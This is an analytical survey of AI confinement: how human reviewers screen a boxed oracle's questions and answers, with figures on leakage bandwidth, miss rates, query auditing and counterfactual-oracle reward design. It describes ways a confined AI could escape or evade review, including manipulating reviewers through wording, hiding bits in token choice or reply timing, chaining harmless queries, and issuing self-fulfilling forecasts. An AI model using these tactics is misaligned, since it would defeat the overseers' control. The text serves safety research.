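# Human review of questions and outputs from a confined AI system

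## What reviewers of a confined AI are asked to do

A confined AI is a system whose operators let it affect the outside world only through a few monitored channels, usually text that people read. Researchers have proposed confinement mainly for systems that may be more capable than their makers and whose goals nobody can vouch for. A reviewer (called an "overseer", "judge" or "mentor" in some papers) reads the system's questions and answers and decides whether to pass them on.

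The idea of confinement comes from computer security. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run another party's program on confidential data and be sure that the program would not pass the data to its owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, for example, and a program could encode the customer's secrets in the amount charged. Restricting the bill's format reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. He also described covert channels, which are not intended to carry information at all, such as a program's effect on the machine's load. Total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, would prevent all of these leaks, but he rejected it as impractical.

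Lampson's program leaked on behalf of its owner, but in the AI case the worry is the system itself. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, set out to define an AI confinement problem in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) extends Lampson's setting from programs with a known specification to agents that learn and act strategically. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, wrote that a container for testing an artificial general intelligence should block unintended channels (such as radio interference and deleted files left on a disk), keep the system away from its own logs, and return the hardware to a clean state after each test. They knew of no software at the time that met every requirement, but they believed engineers could build it. Even a perfect container would leave open the one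 channel that the operators want to keep open.

### Why a useful system needs a reader

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defines a contained machine as one that leaks no classified information, either while computing or in its output. Confining a machine completely to a virtual world would amount to classifying everything about the real world. Such a machine could not help with any real problem, so anyone who wants practical value from it has to let some information out.

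The usual compromise is an oracle, a confined AI whose only permitted act is to answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A shorter companion piece, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013), makes the best case for oracles. Libertarians and communists would want different values in a machine that acts freely, but they could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. That seems right as a specification, but it doesn't help someone with a running oracle judge whether the oracle meets it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that even a perfectly boxed oracle still affects the world, though only through its answers.

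Operators can narrow the channel. Armstrong considers an oracle that may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which limits each answer to at most 1.6 bits. Allowing the first three figures of a probability raises that to about ten bits, and a paragraph of free text can carry hundreds. A narrow channel slows any attempt to manipulate the reader, but the total information still grows with every question. Babcock and colleagues class a restriction to a few multiple-choice questions as "heavy" containment, which they consider effective against persuasion but say makes the system much less useful and much harder to study.

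Lampson's remedy for the bill was to have the customer work out the amount beforehand from the owner's published specifications, so that the program has no influence over it. This does not work for oracles in general, since a customer who could work out the answer beforehand would hardly need an oracle. A partial exception is the safe question, which people could answer without the superintelligent system. For all other questions, somebody has to read text whose content nobody could determine in advance.

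### Questions that the system writes

In the oracle picture people ask and the machine answers, and the older literature accordingly deals mostly with answers. Many arrangements also have the system asking. An AI-generated question is any question that the system writes, and there are four kinds:

- A request for information. A system that draws up hospital rotas asks how many nurses work on the night shift.
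- A request for permission. A system that looks after a company's files asks whether it may delete all logs older than ninety days.
- A sub-question of a larger task. A system that is costing a bridge hands one part of the job to a person or to another model: how much steel does a forty-metre span need?
- A question proposed for an oracle. A system that assists a shipyard suggests that the staff ask an oracle which of two alloys will last longer in sea water.

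A reviewer has something different to worry about in each of these cases. With the nurses, any danger is mostly in the reply. With the logs, the danger is the deletion that a "yes" would start. The question about steel may be harmless on its own but part of a project that the reviewer would stop if she saw all of it.

The alloy question gives one system influence over what people ask another, and the choice of question can matter a great deal. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an oracle that predicts a certain stock will rise. Investors who read the prediction may bid up the price and make it come true. They think the worst questions to ask an oracle whose answers people always see are those where giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. A system that drafts questions for an oracle could favour such questions, by accident or otherwise.

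### Information flows both ways

The wording of a question influences the reviewer who reads it, even when nothing in the question is false. Suppose the file-keeping system needs approval to delete all logs older than ninety days. If it asks, "May I free the space that tonight's backup needs?", it gives the reviewer a reason to agree without mentioning that the logs will be lost. The reviewer would know what was being deleted if the system asked, "May I delete all logs older than ninety days?"

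Armstrong considers social engineering, or manipulating people rather than machines, an oracle's most dangerous tool, and expects a capable oracle to find each reader's weak points and exploit rivalries inside the institution that runs it. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a system that offers to cure a guard's sick relative in exchange for its freedom. Babcock and colleagues add that a picture can hide a message or an attack on the software that displays it. They conclude that people should not hold two-way conversations with an untrusted system above some unspecified level of intelligence, and that above a higher level, also unspecified, people should handle even its logs with great care.

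The reply gives the system more than the answer it asked for. If the answer to the rota question is "eleven", the system also learns roughly how large the hospital is and that the staff will answer questions of this sort. Armstrong doubted that operators could do much about this by restricting what they tell an oracle. His argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce a given piece of data. Short programs roughly correspond to simple explanations, and a reasoner who weighed every explanation of a message by its simplicity would learn everything the message could reveal. Nobody can compute that weighting exactly, but a superintelligent system would approximate it better than its operators, so they cannot work out how much they are revealing. The argument does not estimate how much information leaks, and it applies with much less force to a system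 of ordinary ability. It does suggest that reviewers cannot rely on their sense of having revealed nothing when the system is far more capable than they are.

When reviewers block a question, the system learns at least that they rejected that wording. One defence is to make the system forget. Lampson required that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next, and Armstrong likewise recommends resetting an oracle after each run. This works well enough for single questions but badly for a week-long task, because a system that forgets the answer to its request for permission gains nothing by asking. Deployed systems may also know a good deal before they ask anything. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises the question of what context an oracle should have about its users, and mentions their query history, subscription tier and any available private information.

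### What a successful review requires

For a review to succeed, the reviewer has to see everything relevant, understand it, and reach a decision that the system has not steered. Failing at any one of these is enough to let an unsafe question through.

Babcock and colleagues say that programmers who inspect a system's internal state should see the computation that is really taking place, not a view that the system has arranged for them. A reviewer who has only the text of a question sees far less. She does not know why the system asked it or what it will do with the reply. She may not know what else it has asked, either, and Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that outputs that are each safe alone can be dangerous in combination. A reviewer who takes questions one at a time could therefore judge each one correctly and still miss a danger in the combination. The problem of giving a reviewer enough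 of the system's information to judge its acts correctly is called informed oversight.

Full access would not be enough. Armstrong imagines an oracle that gives people brilliant technology containing "poison pills" that they cannot detect. The engineers would have the entire blueprint but miss the poison pills because of the capability gap, the difference in ability between the system and its reviewer on the task under review.

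The evidence these papers cite for steering is a set of informal games. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI, and other people played gatekeepers who would receive $10 if they kept him in. Armstrong reports that Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of five attempts, and Babcock and colleagues report that others have repeated the result. Five games for small stakes cannot support an estimate of how often trained staff would give in. The gatekeepers were also deciding whether to release the "AI", which is a more conspicuous decision than whether to let one question pass. The games do show that a person using only text can sometimes change the mind of someone who had a reason to refuse.

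### Miss rate and false alarm rate

Two figures describe how well a reviewer performs. The miss rate is the share of unsafe items that the reviewer lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe items that the reviewer blocks. A reviewer can easily bring either rate to zero by letting the other rise. For example, blocking every item eliminates misses but makes the system useless.

Suppose a system writes 10,000 questions, of which 10 are unsafe. The reviewers miss one of the unsafe questions (10%) and wrongly block 5% of the 9,990 safe ones.

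| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| All | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the blocked questions are unsafe, or about one for every 55 harmless ones. Anyone who rechecks the blocked questions may well conclude that the reviewers are too strict, even though one unsafe question has passed. The proportions result more from the rarity of unsafe questions than from carelessness. Reviewers who wrongly blocked only 1% of harmless questions would still block about 109 questions in total to catch the same 9 unsafe ones.

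How serious a 10% miss rate is depends on what one unsafe question can do. If the worst outcome is a wasted afternoon, 10% is very good. If a single miss could be disastrous, the relevant number is the chance of at least one miss. With ten unsafe questions and an independent 90% chance of catching each, that chance is about 65%. If the system may reword a blocked question and submit it once more, its chance of getting the question past the same reviewers rises from 10% to 19%, even if it learns nothing from the first refusal.

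The two errors also differ in how easily they are noticed. Lampson observed that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its incorrect outputs, while one that leaks generally leaves no sign. Similarly, someone who needed an answer will complain about a wrongly blocked question, but an unsafe question that passed looks like all the other approved ones. Complaints will therefore tend to make reviewers more lenient, unless someone checks the approved questions for unsafe ones.

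Armstrong proposes asking an oracle only questions that people could solve given enough time, then randomly picking perhaps a thousand of its answers after it has given them and testing those exhaustively. He expects this to give a good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness however many questions people ask. It would give a good estimate of how often the answers are bad, but it could miss rare failures entirely. If 10 answers in 10,000 were bad, a random thousand would include none of them about 35% of the time.

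### What kinds of evidence exist

Most of the works above argue from first principles. Other researchers have built mathematical models of a system and its reviewer, run laboratory trials with AI systems, asked people to judge work they could not have done themselves, and observed review in everyday use. No experiment has tested review of a system far beyond human ability.

Measuring a miss rate in such an experiment requires someone who knows which items were unsafe, and it is hard to see who that would be when the work is beyond every human expert. Narrow fields with a clear outcome partly avoid this problem. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes having people play chess on the advice of oracles, some helpful and others sabotaging, to learn how much it matters how long the oracle's messages are and whether the player may question it. It rates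 the oracle approach as only moderately promising, and likely to work for a short period at best.

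## The proposal that experts approve each question

Yampolskiy's 2012 paper on the confinement problem, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, also proposes a way of using an oracle. People would ask it only safe questions, meaning ones they could also answer without its help. Each question would have two possible answers, about equally likely beforehand, and a group of experts would check the question before anyone asked it. Simple programs that could not release the system would handle all contact with it, so no guard would ever talk to it.

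His example is a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and she thinks they are equally likely to succeed. She asks the oracle which to try first, and it replies with a single bit indicating one of the two. If the answer is wrong, humanity still gets the right cure three years later.

On the simplest reading, exactly one of the two cures works. If the scientist chose between them by coin toss, she would find it in four and a half years on average (three if she picks the right one first, six if not). Following the oracle's advice would take three years if the oracle is truthful and six if it is lying. She would gain or lose a year and a half compared with the coin, so following the oracle seems a reasonable bet if she has any grounds for trusting it.

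### Testing the case for safety

Yampolskiy counts the even odds as a safeguard, but they don't make the oracle's answer more trustworthy and, if anything, make it harder to doubt. A scientist who gave one cure a 99% chance would want an explanation if the oracle named the other, but if she gave each a 50% chance, she would have no reason to object to either answer.

The even odds do limit the damage, because the scientist would have been content to toss a coin. Suppose one of the two cures has a dangerous defect that nobody has noticed. A coin toss would pick that cure half the time, and a hostile oracle that knows of the defect would pick it every time, so the oracle at most doubles the risk. The factor grows with the number of options, however. Given a list of 1,024 equally attractive compounds, a hostile oracle can turn a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing the worst one into a certainty.

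The condition that people could answer the question themselves is more useful, because it means that they can check the answer, as the scientist does when her first cure fails. Yampolskiy's conclusion that the oracle speeds up progress without changing the outcome seems too strong. If both cures work, a scientist who succeeds with one may never develop the other, and the oracle will have determined which drug people take. Her trial will also miss some faults, since she will notice within three years that a cure does not work, but not that it damages the liver after twenty. The word "could" is also vague. Given enough centuries people might answer almost anything, so the experts would have to decide how much time and money to allow.

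The one-bit answer is the soundest part of the argument, since a single bit leaves very little room for a hidden message. But this holds only if people observe nothing except the bit. If the oracle may reply at any second within a minute, the moment of its reply can carry almost six more bits (log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9). Operators could prevent this by having a simple program release every answer at a fixed time, but simple programs have flaws too. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) found that every major product for isolating software had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years.

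Yampolskiy believed that his protocol was verifiably secure against leaks even if the AI had read a full description of it. His claim covers only how much information gets out, not whether the one bit is true or what people will do with it.

The panel has an easier job than most reviewers of a confined AI, because people wrote the question and the experts need not understand the oracle. They only need to know their own field well enough to judge that people could find the answer and that the two possible answers are roughly equally likely. They should also ask whether either answer would lead to something intolerable. The definition of a safe question does not include this check, so a burglar's question about which of two bank vaults to try first could count as safe.

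More experts help if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose that each expert misses 10% of unsafe questions and wrongly objects to 5% of safe ones, and that a single objection blocks a question. Three experts would then have a miss rate of 0.1% and a false alarm rate of about 14%. But three toxicologists who learned from the same textbooks will tend to overlook the same things, and their joint miss rate could be anywhere up to 10%. (Examination boards and the makers of AI benchmarks also have experts vet questions, though mainly for clarity and correctness.)

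### Too few questions, and the temptation to allow more

Few questions seem to meet all the conditions and still be worth asking. People want a superintelligent oracle mostly for problems they can't solve. "How do we cure cancer?" has far more than two possible answers, and perhaps no human could find a good one. The questions that remain are largely about what to try first.

Experts who approve each question separately can miss the risk posed by a series of questions. A chemist with 1,024 candidate compounds could divide them into two halves, ask the oracle which half contains the best one, and keep dividing the chosen half until ten one-bit answers had led her to a single compound. Each question has even odds, and people could answer it themselves by testing compounds for long enough. But together the ten answers let the oracle choose freely among all 1,024 compounds, which removes the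 protection of giving it only two options. To approve the series, the experts would have to be content with every compound on the list.

A more worrying objection is that users will loosen the rules. After a year of good answers, they will want a reason with each answer, and later a paragraph, and each change will seem small. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues describe a version of this problem, in which a researcher may use a container up to a point, then break something critical to security to get around a limitation. They expect this mainly where a container does not work with the researchers' usual tools or is too irritating to set up.

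Babcock and colleagues' earlier paper treats the matter as a trade-off between security and usability. It classes multiple-choice oracles as heavy containment and also describes light and medium kinds, which are cheaper but less reliable. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, concludes from their work that sensible researchers with limited resources will settle for medium containment. If so, such researchers would not adopt Yampolskiy's protocol, or would not keep to it for long.

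*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a 2022 forum post that builds on the protocol, predicts that managers who are overconfident or think they are in a race will eventually force researchers to remove the safeguards. Its remedies include delaying important decisions and requiring groups rather than individuals to make them. It also defends multiple-choice oracles, even for very intelligent systems, provided that many experts patiently audit the answers.

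Yet the same post recommends slowly increasing the number of bits as confidence in the system grows, which would deliberately loosen the restriction in the way critics fear. Whether this is reasonable depends on where the confidence comes from. A year of correct one-bit answers is good evidence about further one-bit answers but poor evidence about what the system would do if allowed a paragraph, because a system aiming for a wider channel would likely also answer correctly until it got one.

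The post suggests a contest to study how quickly users would give in. One player acts as the researcher, who earns points for correct answers to a list of scientific questions and decides which channels to open to get them. A team of experts in persuasion plays the AI, and the researcher loses heavily if the AI escapes. This would improve on Yudkowsky's games, in which the gatekeeper had nothing to gain from a longer conversation. In the contest, as in a laboratory, refusing to open a channel can mean missing out on answers.

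Yampolskiy's claims for the protocol were mostly modest. In *The AI containment problem*, a later essay that restates the proposal, he considers long-term secure confinement unlikely and hopes only to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. In Live Science's *Humanity Must 'Jail' Dangerous AI to Avoid Doom, Expert Says*, he described a "Catch-22" in which researchers cannot fully test the safeguards until a superintelligent system exists, but need working safeguards to build one safely. He suggested using confinement on systems below human level and updating it as the systems improve.

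The 2017 guidelines, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, are more optimistic. They credit him with ways to limit communication so that even a superintelligent AI could not trick an operator into doing something dangerous, but they leave open how much information can pass safely. Yampolskiy (2022), however, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Requiring experts to approve each question is easiest to defend as a temporary measure for systems that are not far more capable than their users.

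### When the system writes the question

Under the protocol, people write the questions and the oracle answers one bit at a time. The safety argument changes substantially if the system writes the questions.

Experts can apply the definition of a safe question to questions that the system proposes for an oracle, by considering whether people could answer them unaided. The definition does not help them screen questions that the system asks its operators, because the system is normally asking for something that people know and it does not. "How many nurses work on the night shift?" and "What is the code for the server room?" both meet the definition. A reviewer needs to consider two things that the definition does not cover: what the reply would reveal and what the system could do with it.

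A yes-or-no question gives the asker the most information when both replies are equally likely, so the questions that best fit the protocol are also the ones that tell the system the most. Twenty such replies are enough to single out one person among a million.

The question itself is now an output of the system, and can carry far more than one bit. One way to limit this is to have the system choose from a list that experts have already approved. Choosing one of 1,024 questions conveys at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the system writes its own question using a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token can convey up to log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so a 100-token question can convey up to about 1,560 bits.

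The larger figure is an upper limit that no sensible question would reach, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish and a reviewer would notice. Even if only eight continuations looked natural at each point, a question of 100 tokens could carry 300 bits. The system could use that freedom to hide a message or, more simply, to choose the wording most likely to get a "yes".

The difference in bits also determines when people can review the questions. At five minutes per question, experts could read all 1,024 entries on the list in about 85 hours, before the system had chosen any of them. They could discuss the difficult ones and wait a day before deciding. The number of possible 100-token questions has 470 digits, so nobody can read them all in advance. A reviewer has to read a free question after the system has written it, usually while the system's work waits for her decision, and the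 system may have tailored the question to her.

A system limited to an approved list of questions still decides which one to ask and when, so a hundred choices can convey 1,000 bits. The list will also lack any question that nobody foresaw, which may be the most worth asking.

The number of bits is only a rough guide to danger. Ten bits, for example, are enough to blame a fault on any one of 1,024 employees. The 2022 forum post treats every bit that people read from the system as a risk, because it may help the system manipulate them, and recommends opening a channel only if the expected benefit outweighs that risk. On this view, an automated test that reports a percentage is preferable to having people read all the outputs. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* concedes that raw bits may not be the right measure, since the same amount of information is less risky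 when people have time to examine it. Low-bandwidth oracles similarly limit the amount of information in each answer.

### Why questions cannot be judged one at a time

Each of the chemist's ten questions was harmless, but together they were risky. Privacy researchers have a well-developed theory of such cases, called query auditing. It deals with people who try to extract secrets from databases, rather than with AI.

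A statistical database holds private records, such as salaries, and answers questions only about groups. An auditor, usually a program, decides whether to answer each query. Suppose someone asks for the total pay of Ann, Ben and Carla, which is 150,000, and then for the total pay of Ann and Ben, which is 98,000. Neither answer alone reveals a salary, but subtracting the second from the first shows that Carla earns 52,000.

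The auditor therefore has to determine whether the answer to each new query, combined with all the earlier answers, would reveal something forbidden (Shmatikov, *Query Auditing*, university lecture slides). To prevent a breach, the auditor has to check each query as it arrives, because reviewing the record afterwards can only discover a breach that has already happened.

How much a set of answers reveals also depends on what the asker already knows. Shmatikov gives three sums over four unknown values: x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. If the values can be any numbers, the equations have infinitely many solutions, and the asker can't work out any of the four. Now suppose the asker knows that each value records whether a patient has a certain disease, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The last two equations show that x and y are equal, so the first becomes 2x + w = 1. Since x can only be 0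 or 1, it has to be 0. That makes y 0 and both w and z 1, so the asker learns which two patients have the disease and which two do not.

Refusing a query can itself reveal private information. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Kobbi Nissim, adapted here to salaries, the asker learns that three people earn 150,000 in total and then asks for the highest of the three salaries. The auditor refuses. The answer would give away someone's salary only if it were 50,000, because all three would then have to earn exactly that. If it were 60,000, the auditor could have answered, because the asker would not know whose salary it was. The asker can work this out, so the refusal reveals all three salaries.

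A refusal can also reveal information when combined with later answers. Suppose that pupils' marks run from 0 to 100 and that the auditor must not let anyone learn a mark to within one point. Someone asks for the sum of two pupils' marks, and the auditor refuses. The asker can infer that both marks are very close to 0 or both very close to 100, since any other sum would have left the marks uncertain enough for the auditor to answer. He then asks for the sum of the second and third pupils' marks and learns that it is 50. The second mark cannot be near 100, so the first two are near 0 and the third is near 50.

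Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed auditors whose decisions the asker could have predicted. The 2013 journal version is titled *Denials leak information*. A simulatable auditor decides from the queries and the earlier answers, without looking at the data behind the new answer. Once the asker knows the total pay of three people, such an auditor refuses to give the highest salary, whatever the salaries are, so the refusal reveals nothing about them. The drawback is a higher false alarm rate, because the auditor also refuses some queries whose answers would have done no harm. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes a later method meant to remove the danger from refusals for several kinds of query at once, including sums and maximums.

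Much of this also applies to a reviewer of AI-generated questions. Suppose a system asks whether the backup server is in the north building, and the reviewer says no. It then asks about the south building, and she refuses to answer because the true answer is yes, which reveals where the server is. She would have done better to refuse every question about the server's location, including those with harmless answers. To apply such rules, she needs a record of what the system has asked and what people have told it. If there are several reviewers, they need to share that record. Resetting the system between tasks makes the reviewer's job easier.

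The parallel is far from complete. A database auditor has a precise definition of a secret and can use algebra to check whether a set of answers reveals it. Nobody can list in advance everything a confined AI should not learn, and a reviewer may have little idea what the AI already knows from its training. The theory also covers only what the asker learns, so it doesn't help with a question whose wording misleads the reviewer, or with a request for permission to do something that is itself dangerous. Even for information leaks, it is best seen as showing the minimum a reviewer must do. Judging queries one at a time fails even for three salaries and simple addition, so it is unlikely to work for free text.

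### Limiting the number of uses

If every use of a system carries some risk that review cannot remove, operators can reduce the total risk by using it less. Turchin proposes counting each use of a full-strength system as a "tick" and keeping the number of ticks as low as possible. If each tick has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance that n ticks cause no catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per question, that chance is about 90% for 1,000 questions and about 37% for 10,000.

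Turchin compares an oracle with a self-driving car, which makes decisions constantly. He suggests that an ideal car would make at most one fatal error in a million hours of driving, or 3.6 billion seconds. An oracle whose owners want help with a few great problems, such as ageing, might need to give only a limited number of answers, so its error rate per decision could be much higher. A 10% chance of catastrophe is still very high, and he offers the figures as an illustration.

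The 1 in 10,000 risk would be hard to establish. To be 95% confident that the risk is no higher, operators would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, thirty times the number of uses they are trying to make safe. The trials would also have to be realistic enough that the system behaved as it would in use.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent and constant. Independence matters little here. With a 1 in 10,000 risk on each of the 1,000 uses, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5% if the failures are independent and cannot exceed 10% however they are related.

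Whether the risk per use stays constant matters much more. If it doubled after every 250 questions, the chance of getting through all 1,000 would fall from 90% to about 69%. There is reason to expect some increase, because a system with a memory learns from the replies it receives, and its reviewers may relax. The salary example also shows that an earlier question can make an otherwise harmless one dangerous.

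The risk also depends on how capable the system is. Turchin uses IQ as a loose scale and supposes that an oracle with an IQ of 100 could run a billion times without endangering the world, while one with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once. A limit on the number of uses can therefore help only with systems between these extremes, and he admits that nobody knows the level at which gaining further capabilities becomes easy.

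What counts as one use also matters. Turchin suggests asking an oracle to write the code for a narrower AI that would search for life-extending drugs, so that the oracle has to run only once. That one use could produce many thousands of bits of code, and people would have to review a program written by a system more capable than any of them. Yampolskiy's scientist would need to ask her oracle thousands of questions to receive as much information.

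## Oracle designs that remove the motive to influence readers

Yampolskiy's protocol and Turchin's limit on uses restrict what an oracle can do but do not change its aims. Another approach is to design the oracle's rewards so that it gains nothing by influencing the people who read its answers. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong thought that controlling an oracle's motives had the most room for improvement. Engineers already understood physical barriers fairly well, and he considered tests meant to catch a misbehaving oracle too uncertain to rely on. *Thinking inside the box* was less hopeful about quick progress, since the general problem of controlling a superintelligent system had proved considerably harder than expected.

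Armstrong also saw a danger in the obvious method of rewarding the oracle when people approve of its answers. Such an oracle learns which responses lead people to give rewards, so the training also teaches it social engineering. He mentioned that an oracle might be made indifferent to how its answers affect people, and later worked out a reward scheme with much the same purpose.

### Why an oracle may gain by influencing its readers

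Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the problem as a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. After someone asks a question, the oracle chooses either one of the ordinary outputs o₁ to oₙ or another output, e. The ordinary outputs end the episode. Output e eventually leads people to release the oracle, which then gets the maximum possible reward, so an oracle that maximises reward will choose e.

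This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that e exists. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this assumption because nobody knows how easily an oracle could manipulate people, and a design that is safe against an arbitrarily intelligent oracle should also be safe against a weaker one. The model can't be used to estimate how likely an escape is, but it shows that the motive arises because the reward depends on what happens after someone reads the output.

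The same motive can arise without an escape. Suppose a ministry asks an oracle to forecast the price of wheat in three months, and the oracle earns 1,000 points minus the square of its error in dollars per tonne. If nobody hears a forecast, the price is equally likely to be $190 or $210. A forecast of $200 is off by $10 either way and earns 900 points. But suppose a forecast of $250 would set off panic buying and push the price to exactly $250. That forecast would earn the full 1,000 points, and anyone who checked the oracle's record would find it perfectly accurate.

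### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is never rewarded for an answer that people read. A random event decides whether people will read each answer. Usually they will, and the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down before reading the answer. Occasionally there is an "erasure", in which nobody ever reads the answer and an automated system scores it against the real outcome once that is known.

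The reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is the score. I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S must be a proper scoring rule, meaning the oracle gets its highest expected score by reporting the value it expects. The rule for wheat prices qualifies. A forecast of $190 would earn 1,000 points half the time and 600 the other half, for an average of 800, while a forecast of $200 would earn 900.

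Now suppose that the operators hide and score 1 answer in 100.

| Forecast | Ordinary oracle, always read and scored | Counterfactual oracle, hidden (1 in 100) | Counterfactual oracle, read (99 in 100) | Counterfactual oracle, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 900 | 900 | 0 | 9 |
| $250 | 1,000 | −1,600 | 0 | −16 |

A hidden forecast of $250 causes no panic, so the price is still $190 or $210. The forecast is off by $60 or $40, the squared error averages 2,600, and the score averages −1,600. The 99 forecasts that people read each score 0 whatever they contain, so the oracle's total would not change if one started a panic or persuaded a guard to open the box. Hiding 1 answer in 1,000 would shrink both averages tenfold but leave $200 as the better forecast.

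The other 99 answers are useful only because the oracle cannot predict which answer will be hidden, so it has to answer the same way whether or not people will read the answer. If it could predict this, it would have no reason to make the answers people read sensible or to keep harmful content out of them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the design as alternating between a "read mode" and a "reward mode", so that the oracle cannot influence the world whenever it has an incentive to. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from a causal diagram in which the actual world has no effect on the oracle's reward.

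Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw a forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people did see it, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, it forecast 6, and publication raised the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The experiment shows that the training works as intended in a simple case, but the network could output only a profit figure, so it could not have persuaded anyone to release it.

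### What the counterfactual design assumes

The automated scorer must be immune to manipulation. If a hidden answer could trick it into awarding a million points, the oracle would benefit from trying even at odds of 1 in 100. The oracle must also be unable to influence the random event. In the wheat example, an oracle that expects 900 points for a hidden answer and none for an answer that people read would gain by making erasures more frequent.

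The design also fails if the oracle's rewards span several episodes. An answer that people read could persuade the ministry to ask easier questions next year, which would raise the oracle's later scores. Operators can end each episode's rewards before anyone reads the answer, but this does not guarantee that a trained system will pursue only the rewards they intended.

Many useful questions have no answer that a program could check later. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If an erasure occurs, the doctors have to test the treatment anyway and let the scorer use the result. If they test only treatments that the oracle has recommended, the scorer has no result to use. For a question such as how a country should reform its pensions, it is unclear what the scorer would measure.

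An erasure also leaves people without an answer, and they must not ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict what will happen after people read the second oracle's answer, which would bring back the influence that the erasure was meant to remove. A ministry that needs the answer for an imminent budget may find this rule hard to keep.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. People would then receive every answer, but no real erasure would test whether the model was right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly suggests asking an AI to assume that its output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. If this assumption contradicts the AI's training data, however, the probability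 may be undefined and any answer could seem valid. The paper also proposes having a second instance of the AI judge whether revealing the first one's answer would cause harm. The second instance would then do part of the reviewer's job, but it might share the first one's mistakes.

### Predictions that change when people read them

Even a perfect counterfactual oracle describes a world in which nobody read its answer, which is often what people want from a warning. In a simplified Covid-19 example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), policymakers impose social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many infections above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half leads to few infections and any other forecast leads to many, so no single forecast can be right.

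If policymakers would do nothing without a forecast, a counterfactual oracle would predict many infections. The prediction would be false once they acted on it, but it would have given them the warning they needed. The paper's own solution is a conditional forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it. Both parts remain correct whatever the policymakers do.

Warnings are an easy case, because the readers want the prediction to fail. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer generally describes the wrong world, since people who ask a question know they will read the answer. His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing her investors will also see the answer. An announcement of 10% or 90% would make itself correct, and so would 80%, though only precariously. An oracle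 whose answer must remain true after publication can therefore choose among three futures for her company.

Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities built by a fixed rule. The set starts with the chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, which is 40% in his example. The rule then adds the chance that would result from announcing 40%, about 31%, and keeps adding the results of announcing any part of the set until nothing new appears. In the example, the final set lies between 10% and 40%, with gaps. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling answer gives the whole range from 10% to 90%, which would not help the founder much.

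The rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose if it honestly estimates how people would react. Those estimates are hard to test because only the estimate for the answer it gives can be compared with a real outcome. Heitzig lists this as an open problem.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on a fixed body of data, so that the consequences of its answers never feed back into its training. Separate code controls whether an answer is released. If several answers would each come true if announced, that code selects one using explicit criteria that people can audit.

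Bengio and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. If the share were one in a million and training could increase it a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a thousand. They argue that the real values are small but do not measure them. Their guarantee also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

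### The low-bandwidth oracle

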